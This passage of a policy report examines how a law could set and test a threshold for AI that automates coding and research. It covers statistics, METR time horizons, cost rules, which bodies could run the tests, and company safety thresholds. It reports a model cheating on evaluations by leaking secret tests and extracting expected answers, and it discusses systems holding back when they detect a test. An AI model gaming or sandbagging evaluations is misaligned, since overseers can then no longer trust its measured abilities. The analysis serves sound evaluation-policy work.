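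These figures assume a fixed bar. If the agency used the non-inferiority design, it would also have to estimate the engineers' pass rate, which adds uncertainty. If the AI and the engineers both truly pass 90% of tasks, the margin is 10 points, and the error rate and power stay the same, each side would need to attempt about 112 tasks. A margin of 5 points would raise that to about 446.

These tasks all have to be independent, but in practice many resemble each other. METR (2026) said in March that its suite of about 230 tasks came from only about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 somewhat similar tasks. A system that can solve one task in a family can probably solve others, so a second success adds less information than the first. If tasks came in families of three and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the agency would need twice as many tasks, 166 instead of 83. Repeated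 attempts do not solve this problem. METR typically lets a model try each task eight times, which improves the estimate for that task but adds no information about other kinds of work.

### The same score, two opposite findings

Suppose an agency runs a smaller test and the system passes 45 of 50 tasks, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, using the common Wilson method, runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result does not establish that the true pass rate is above the 80% bar.

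The passing score also depends on how much error the agency accepts. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which is the FDA's convention. With the 5% one-sided error in the example above, 45 passes is just enough, because a system whose true rate was exactly 80% would do that well only 4.8% of the time. If the rule said only "with 95% confidence", one side could argue for the 5% standard, which 45 passes meets, and the other for the 2.5% standard, which it doesn't.

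The burden of proof matters more than the error rate. A law could impose a duty once someone shows that the system's pass rate is above 80%, or impose it unless someone shows that the rate is below 80%. With 50 tasks and a 95% interval, the duty would start at 46 passes under the first rule and at 35 under the second, so a score from 35 to 45 would trigger it only under the second.

| System's true pass rate | Chance of triggering if it must be "shown to be above" 80% | Chance of triggering if it must be "not shown to be below" 80% |
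|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 0% | 57% |
| 85% | 11% | over 99% |
| 90% | 43% | almost 100% |

The "shown to be above" rule hardly ever gives a false alarm, but more than half the time it misses a system whose true rate is 90%. The "not shown to be below" rule almost never misses a system that has crossed the threshold, but more than half the time it flags one whose true rate is 70%. Adding tasks reduces both errors, while changing the burden of proof reduces one and increases the other.

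The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a weak test. A drug company has to prove its case, so a small, sloppy trial usually leaves it without an approval. If an AI agency has to prove that a system crossed the threshold, a small test protects the company that built it. Even if the system passed 13 tasks out of 13, the agency couldn't prove that its true success rate was above 80%, since a system at exactly 80% would pass all 13 tasks 5.5% of the time. METR's suite would protect companies in this way on long tasks, since so few of those tasks have measured human times.

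Congress could leave the burden of proof to general law. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, the side proposing an order has to prove its case unless a statute provides otherwise, usually by showing only that it is more likely true than not. A score of 45 out of 50 easily meets that standard, although it does not meet the FDA's. A statute should therefore specify who has to prove that the threshold was crossed and how certain the proof must be. A duty to report could apply unless the system is shown to be below the threshold, while a pause would need something closer to proof that it is above.

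A real case came up in November. Anthropic has set itself a threshold for the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is a doubling, nobody has shown whether Anthropic is above or below it. The estimate doesn't exactly match Anthropic's wording, because METR attributed only about 80% of the speedup to AI. But under a law with a threshold of two, the outcome would have depended entirely on who had the burden of proof.

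### What METR's measurements reveal about thresholds

METR usually reports a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic note that requiring 80% success made the horizon about five times shorter in METR's original data. At that ratio, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 8 hours at 80%.

The choice of success rate can move a legal deadline by many months. METR's latest tests of public models, presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish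 tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If those figures refer to METR's usual 50% success rate and the trend continues, models would reach month-long tasks in about seven months. They would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks about eight months after that.

The measurements are also least precise where a legal threshold would require the most precision. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR more often has to guess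 the human times for long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, still concluded from the result that her forecasts had been much too conservative. That is a reasonable use of a noisy measurement, but a regulator could not have used the same result to decide whether the model's time horizon was above 40 hours.

Cheating creates a different kind of uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its basic harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

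| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

If a law had set the line at 40 hours, the scoring method would have decided whether the model crossed it. Each of the three methods has a sensible justification and a serious flaw. Counting cheating as success can cause false alarms, because breaking into a grader does not show that a model can do the engineer's job. Counting it as failure can miss a crossing, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. It also gives a company that wants to stay below the line less reason to train its model not to cheat. The neutral-sounding option, discarding the attempts, left no data for GPT-5.6 Sol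 on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

A better rule would require the tester to fix the loophole and run the task again. The tester could keep the engineers' results unless the fix changed the task, so rerunning it would mostly take computing time. The agency would still need a written definition of cheating, and it would have to settle the instructions first. METR thinks the exact wording of a task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

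METR did not consider any of its three figures reliable. It used the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was probably sound judgment, but the conclusion did not come from the test. A company facing a pause would want to know what an agency planned to do in the same situation.

Success rates on ordinary work inside AI companies are much lower than those on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. An equal mix of the two would give 52%, while a mix of 90% monitoring and 10% software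 would give 74%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from data like these that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about 4 hours. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so the true number is uncertain, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. If the legal threshold were 80% success on one-hour tasks, AI would already have met it on METR's tasks but would still be some way short of it in OpenAI's daily work.

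A model could score near the top or near zero depending on where a test draws the line between coding and choosing what to research. Newsroom America reports that METR, in its latest tests, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations takes judgment as well as code, and the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out choosing what to research.

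### Speed, cost and the size of the company

The original definition also includes a multiplier of 30 for speed, another of 30 for the number of agents, and a limit of 5% of the company's compute budget. None of these numbers marks a point at which AI becomes dangerous. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because it was roughly the share of compute they expected AI companies to spend on automating research by the time the milestone was reached.

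A company can meet the cost requirement by waiting for prices to fall, as well as by buying chips or laying off engineers. Suppose a company has 500 research engineers, and so needs 15,000 agents, and spends $20 billion a year on compute. Five percent of that budget is $1 billion, so if the agents run all year, the company can pay about $7.60 an hour for each. If an agent at the required speed costs $100 an hour today, the company does not have a superhuman coder, however good the agent's work is.

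According to Schwarz, the AI Futures forecasters assumed that the cost of producing a given amount of AI output would fall about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected about tenfold. With the same model, this company would cross the line in about 8 months at the faster rate and about 13 at the slower one. A chip shortage could push the price up again, and a company that had already crossed the line could then claim to be back below it.

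The agency would also have to decide which price to use. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, measured at the prices it charges customers. A company that owns its chips may pay much less to run its own model, and without a rule it could choose whichever figure kept it under the threshold.

The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Lifland originally estimated that going from human cost and speed to the 30-times requirements would take about seven months, but he had calculated with speed and cost when he should have used speed and the number of copies. After a correction to the forecast in December 2025, the estimate was about nine months using one set of data and almost two years using another.

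A simpler legal test would require only that the AI take no longer and cost no more than the engineer on each task. Lifland and Jurkovic used a similar cost rule for RE-Bench, capping spending on the AI's compute at a person's wages for the same task. At $150 an hour, a month-long task would allow the AI $24,000 of compute, whether the company employed 50 engineers or 5,000. This test would trigger earlier than the full definition, perhaps by as much as the forecasters' nine months to two years. It would also produce more false alarms, since the company might not yet be able to afford enough agents to change the pace of its research.

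Even this simpler test depends on prices. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. If METR had assumed $300 an hour, the cost of human work would have doubled, and the better models would have had higher horizons without writing better code. An agency that used a cost limit would therefore have to publish the hourly wage and the price of compute along with the tasks, and keep both fixed until the next revision.

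## Who would run the test, and on which version of the system?

After an agency sets the tasks, the passing score and the prices, someone has to run the test. The organizations that know most about testing AI on coding and research have no legal right to demand access to a company's model. Some current bills would give outside auditors that access, but most of these auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which it could do even while its AI replaces its engineers.

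### The candidates

The developer can run the test most easily, because it has the model, the computing power and the engineers who know how to get good work out of it. It would also bear the consequences if the system reached the milestone. A law could reasonably have the developer run a published test first and report the score, but a government would want someone else to confirm a result that decides whether training stops.

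In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, which no statute established. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, so a later secretary could presumably close it. Developers give it their models voluntarily. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June order encourages them to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

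CAISI has some relevant experience. In late 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the tests included software and AI development. Money is a tighter limit than experience, because Congress allowed the predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, and the human work for an 83-task test would cost about $6 million.

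The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June, would fix much of this. It would write CAISI into law, authorize $100 million a year for three years, and let the center hire experts outside the normal pay rules. It would also require CAISI to assess "progress toward key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", which could include the superhuman coder.

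But the draft also bars any government from using information a company provides to CAISI to regulate the activity the information concerns. If a company gave CAISI a model that crossed the threshold, the company would argue that the score came from information it had provided. CAISI, the government's best tester, might then produce a score that no regulator could use. CAISI's legal basis would also expire after three years. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, that would be March 2030, a few months before Lifland's median date for the automated coder.

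The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, has a larger budget than CAISI, about £66 million a year as of 2025. It has measured how often models complete software tasks that take a person an hour. Like CAISI, it relies on companies' cooperation, because Parliament has not given it the power to demand access to a model. Congress is very unlikely to let a foreign agency decide when an American company has to stop training, but the British institute could help CAISI build and run the test, as it did with other tests in 2024.

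Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to the model and its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it may not apply to a coding system that a company keeps for its own research.

METR probably has the most experience with such tests, but it is a non-profit without legal powers, and a company can turn it away or restrict what it publishes. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Donations provide most of its funding and it does not charge companies for evaluations, which helps its independence, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from them. Because it depends on invitations, it also has some reason to stay on good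 terms with the companies it tests. But Anthropic's invitation this autumn gave METR 11 weeks with the company's internal data, more than twice as long as the period set out in the June order.

The remaining candidate is an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to audit AI developers or test their systems. Its powers would depend on the law that created the license.

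### Outside auditors in current bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, would require two separate reviews. It defines a developer as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a company would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The company would choose the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The audit would not cover coding if the framework didn't mention it.

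"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the verification organization assesses whether the framework is adequate, and the auditor certifies that the company follows it. The verification organization could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, including those the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities invalidated an earlier favorable finding.

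A verification organization applying for a license would have to say which benchmarks and methods it planned to use. These could include a coding test, but the bill does not require one. The organization would have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it could do that without measuring how the model compares with an engineer.

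Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing organizations and letting each improve its methods instead of fixing one method in the statute. This makes sense for judging safeguards, which differ from company to company. For a coding threshold, it would bring back the crash-test dummy problem, because two licensed organizations could give the same system different tasks and reach opposite conclusions. But the bill tells Commerce to set minimum requirements for assessments, and Commerce could use them to make every organization run the same coding test.

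The licensing scheme has other weaknesses as a way to run this test. It protects verification organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the government would have to keep them careful mainly by threatening to revoke their licenses. Its revenue condition would exempt a company that spent $20 billion on research, sold nothing, and used a superhuman coder only on its own projects. The scheme would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in September. If Commerce then issued the first license in January 2028, companies would have until January 2029 to retain a verification organization, about nine months after Kokotajlo expects the automated coder.

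Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire outside auditors. These audits, like the annual federal one, concern the developer's own safety framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws targeted by the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, so the federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would take reports of auditor misconduct. It would not require any company to hire an auditor, and enrollment would not show that an auditor can run a month-long coding test. Of the three state bills, SB 813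 gives private reviewers the most reason to measure what a model can do, but it does not specify a coding test.

### The White House deadline

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, though no law requires it. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 they gave themselves until December 31, 2026, to hire an outside auditor and create an internal team, both of which are to monitor the safety of their models.

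The deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit. The companies also have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor who started in December might have to wait a month for standards to audit against.

Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The areas it lists for monitoring include cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems, but not AI research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor could therefore do everything the accord requires without giving the model a programming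 task. The accord is a voluntary commitment, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

A company facing a pause would have a strong motive to understate its model's ability, and today even a good auditor could not rule that out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work at organizations that might be hired for such audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, but they are admitting a limit on what those organizations can sell.

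| Tester | Power to demand a model | Resources | Independence | Coding or research tests | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has it | Large | None | Extensive | Measures capability |
| CAISI | None | Predecessor had up to $10 million for 2024; June draft would authorize $100 million a year | Government body, open to political pressure | Some | Measures capability |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | About £66 million a year as of 2025 | Foreign government body | Some | Measures capability |
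| METR | None | Donations; dozens of staff | Takes no fees for evaluations; needs companies' cooperation | Extensive | Measures capability |
| Licensed verification organization | Access to systems and records, under the FRONTIER Act | Paid by the developer | License requires independence from the AI industry | None as a licensed body | Judges safeguards; could measure capability |
| Compliance auditor | Access to systems and records, under the FRONTIER Act | Paid by the developer | No shared financial interest | Not required | Checks paperwork and controls |

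### What a private tester may decide

If METR or a licensed organization ran the test, Congress would have to be careful about what legal consequences it attached to the score. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for the rest. The Court objected strongly to private parties having power over other people's businesses. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

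The Court applied the same distinction in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and estimates how much money the fund will need. The Court allowed this because the Commission makes the final decisions.

The law on enforcement by private bodies is less settled. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a private horseracing authority could not enforce federal racing rules when the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its actions only afterward. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts in 2025.

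A law that required training to stop once a licensed organization found that a system had passed 80% of the tasks would therefore invite a legal challenge. A safer law would have the organization report the score to an agency, which would give the company a chance to respond and then decide whether to adopt the result. The duty to stop training would begin only if the agency adopted it. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in roughly this way. A verification organization that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but only the Secretary can order a suspension. The Secretary must then show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.

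Besides formal authority, the agency needs the ability to tell a good test from a bad one. Without its own engineers, it would tend to approve whatever score the private tester submitted. A court might uphold that arrangement, but the tester would in effect be making the decision. CAISI could avoid this without repeating the whole test by rerunning a random sample of the tasks and reading the system's answers. The FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

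The best arrangement is probably for CAISI to own the test, METR or a licensed organization to run it under contract, and the Commerce Department to issue the finding. This would require a statute giving the tester access to the model, because neither CAISI nor METR can compel access now.

### Models that never leave the company

The law also has to say which models the tester can ask for. Many proposals tie testing to release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful AI developers to submit models to an Energy Department program before putting them on the market. The bill would give a government tester the power CAISI lacks, but it has the same gap as the MONITOR Act because it requires testing only before release.

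Suppose a company's engineers start using a new model in April and the company plans to release it in September. A test 30 days before release would take place in August, four months after engineers started using the model. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, by then the company's newest internal model could handle tasks about twice as long as the tested model can.

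The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders restricting internal use and development as well as release. A coding rule could require developers to include a test score in the same quarterly summary.

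Training has no natural point at which to test a model. Developers save copies as they train, and staff may start using an early copy while training continues. A rule could require a test each time the total computing power used in training doubled, which an inspector could check from records. But a late stage of training can add a good deal of coding skill with little extra computing power, and this rule would not require a test then.

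First use is a better starting point. The test could fall due when the company first lets a model change code in its AI research projects, with an exception for a small team that is only testing the model. Companies keep records of who changes their code, so an inspector could check the date. Requiring the test before first use would delay every new model. If meeting the threshold triggers a duty to report, allowing 30 days after first use to finish the test seems more reasonable. If it triggers a pause, the delay might be worth accepting once an earlier model had come close to the threshold.

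### When a changed model needs a new test

AI companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings list their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For a coding test, the assumptions would include the model's weights, its harness, its tools and the computing power it can use on each task.

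The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" would be a poor guide to which version to test. It covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, and the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company could retrain a model to be a much better programmer, use it only internally, and argue that it had made no substantial modification. Commerce would have to write more detailed criteria within 180 days, but it could not easily remove the requirement that the change involve deployment.

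The bill's section on emergency orders is more useful. Unless an order says otherwise, it also covers any model made by changing the restricted model's weights, such as by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It also covers later models that a developer trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A coding rule could similarly presume that once a model has crossed the threshold, its modified versions and successors have crossed it too, unless the company proves otherwise. A finding that a model is below the threshold should not carry over to later versions, since they will usually be better.

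A full retest after every change would be expensive. If each month-long task allows $24,000 of computing, one run of 83 tasks could cost almost $2 million, and monthly retests could cost about $24 million a year. A leading developer can afford that, but CAISI could not at its current scale. A cheaper rule would require the company to run a small automated set of tasks after each significant change. A full test would follow if the score rose by more than the margin of error, and every six months regardless. The company would pay for the computing.

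### One model, two scores

Suppose a tester runs one model on the same coding tasks with two harnesses. The model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's model. It scores 95% with a harness that its developer designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

If a law set the threshold at 80%, the model would score 20 points below it with one harness and 15 points above it with the other, even though both tests were run correctly. A law that said only "the model must score 80%" would leave the company and the agency to argue over which score counted.

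The 60% would be the fairer figure for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. For a trigger, the 95% is more informative, because a regulator wants to know what a company can do with its AI, and the company's engineers will use the best harness they have. In the terms of the Chrysler case, a harness that the government supplies belongs with the dummy, while one that the company built and uses every day is closer to a part of the car.

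A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could leave its best harness out of the test. The rule would therefore need to require the harness that the company's engineers use for similar work, and let the tester inspect the company's systems to confirm it. It would also have to ban hints or stored answers for particular test tasks. The tester could also run the standard harness, in case the company submitted a poor one.

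The law might count a crossing if the system passed with either harness. That rule would give the system two chances to pass by luck. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a crossing, the combined chance could be as high as 10%. The agency could keep the combined chance to 5% or less by limiting each test's chance to 2.5%.

### Attempts and computing budget

Allowing more attempts can raise a score as much as changing the harness. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, and each attempt is independent. If the tester counts a task as passed when any of three attempts succeeds, the system will pass 87.5% of the tasks on average. If the system always completes the same half of the tasks and never the rest, extra attempts make no difference. Real systems probably fall between these cases, so an agency can't use a simple formula to convert a one-attempt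 score into a three-attempt score.

Letting the AI make several attempts is fair if the company could also do that in its own work. If the task is to make a program run faster, the AI can try ten versions and keep the fastest. But when the instructions are vague, somebody has to decide which version is good, and a tester who picks the successful answer has done part of the AI's job.

A rule could handle both situations by allowing the system any number of attempts within a fixed budget but requiring it to submit one answer. On a month-long task with a $24,000 limit, a system that spends $6,000 on each attempt could make four, but it would have to choose among them itself. The agency would set the budget, time limit and price of computing for each task, and decide whether the system may ask a person questions. If the engineers in the comparison can ask the task's author what a vague instruction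 means, the AI should be able to as well.

Running an old model with more computing can also make it a new system for legal purposes. If a company used ten times as much computing on each task, its model might cross the threshold without further training. The tester should therefore record the score at several levels of computing, so that the agency can see whether using more would have changed the result.

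### If the system detects the test

An AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is in a test, which makes a low score harder to interpret than a high one. If a system completes 90% of the tasks and the tester finds no cheating, it can do those tasks, even if it knew it was being tested. If it completes 40%, it may be unable to do the others or may have held back, and the tester often can't tell which from the score alone.

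A high score can therefore support a finding that a system has crossed the threshold, but a low score shows only that the test did not detect a crossing. The agency should word its decision that way, rather than certify that the system is below the threshold, and give the decision an expiry date. The difference matters most under a law that imposes a duty unless the company proves that its system is below the threshold, because a low score alone might not be enough proof.

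## Could developers' own thresholds and records serve as the test?

An outside test of coding ability is slow to build, quickly goes out of date, and may never be run on the models a company keeps to itself. The company's own staff see those models at work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies, and AI companies collect a lot of data on how much of their work AI does. A law could impose a duty when a company crosses its own threshold, or when its records show AI doing a certain share of the work.

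### The thresholds in company policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets two conditions, either of which meets the company's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

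Anthropic illustrates doubling with a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that pace, one year would have to deliver two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

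The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do the work of all research scientists and engineers | Up to five times the cost of the staff |
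| Anthropic, acceleration | Twice the rate of progress, observed or expected | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | The effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
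| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Roughly the cost of the team |

None of these thresholds marks the arrival of a superhuman coder. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower, since an AI could meet it by being a good assistant without matching the best engineer. Anthropic's replacement threshold and Google DeepMind's automation threshold are higher, because the AI would also have to choose what to research. The companies also set different thresholds for speed. If AI doubled the rate at which a company's models improved, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether double counts as "substantially".

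In each case the company makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the thresholds. Anthropic makes a "determination" and explains its reasoning in periodic Risk Reports, which outside experts review. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

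### How Anthropic's threshold moved

In March 2025 Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. By February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", a much higher bar than doing a junior researcher's job. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

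Crossing its threshold for automated research would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. But it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was not simply avoiding a duty. Still, if a 2025 law had required developers to notify the government when they crossed their own thresholds for automated research, Anthropic would have been close to filing on February 10 and much further from it on February 24, with the same model.

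The revision also changed what happens when it is unclear whether a threshold has been met. Under an earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards for a model only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty favored stronger safeguards. Under the current wording, Anthropic has met the research threshold only if it determines that it has. Legislators who copied either version might not realize that they were also choosing who has the burden of proof.

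Companies have reasons to keep revising their commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. That is sensible for a voluntary policy, but a regulated company cannot be allowed to decide which of its obligations have become impractical.

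### Thresholds without measurements

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the published policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would still have scored only 54%.

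The most important finding for a legal trigger is that every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it says it will accept. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The companies also kept a lot of discretion over what to do once a threshold is crossed, using phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

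The grades warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than nuclear power. They also graded the policies of 2025. Anthropic's current research threshold has more numbers than its predecessors, with a factor of two for progress, a factor of five for cost and a minimum of three model generations. But it also uses words like "plausible", "substantially" and "likely", and a company could interpret any of them to conclude that the threshold was met or that it was not.

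This problem already exists because some laws rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million for violating that framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

### A crossing by forecast

Anthropic's threshold was first seriously tested this year. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's models scored too near the top of its best task-based tests for the tests to show differences between them. Anthropic had to rely on trends and judgment instead.

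The public version of the August report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. An agency with only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, but with the private one it would have found the result too close to call. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15.

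METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Cotra read her METR colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking that it had not done so by mid-July.

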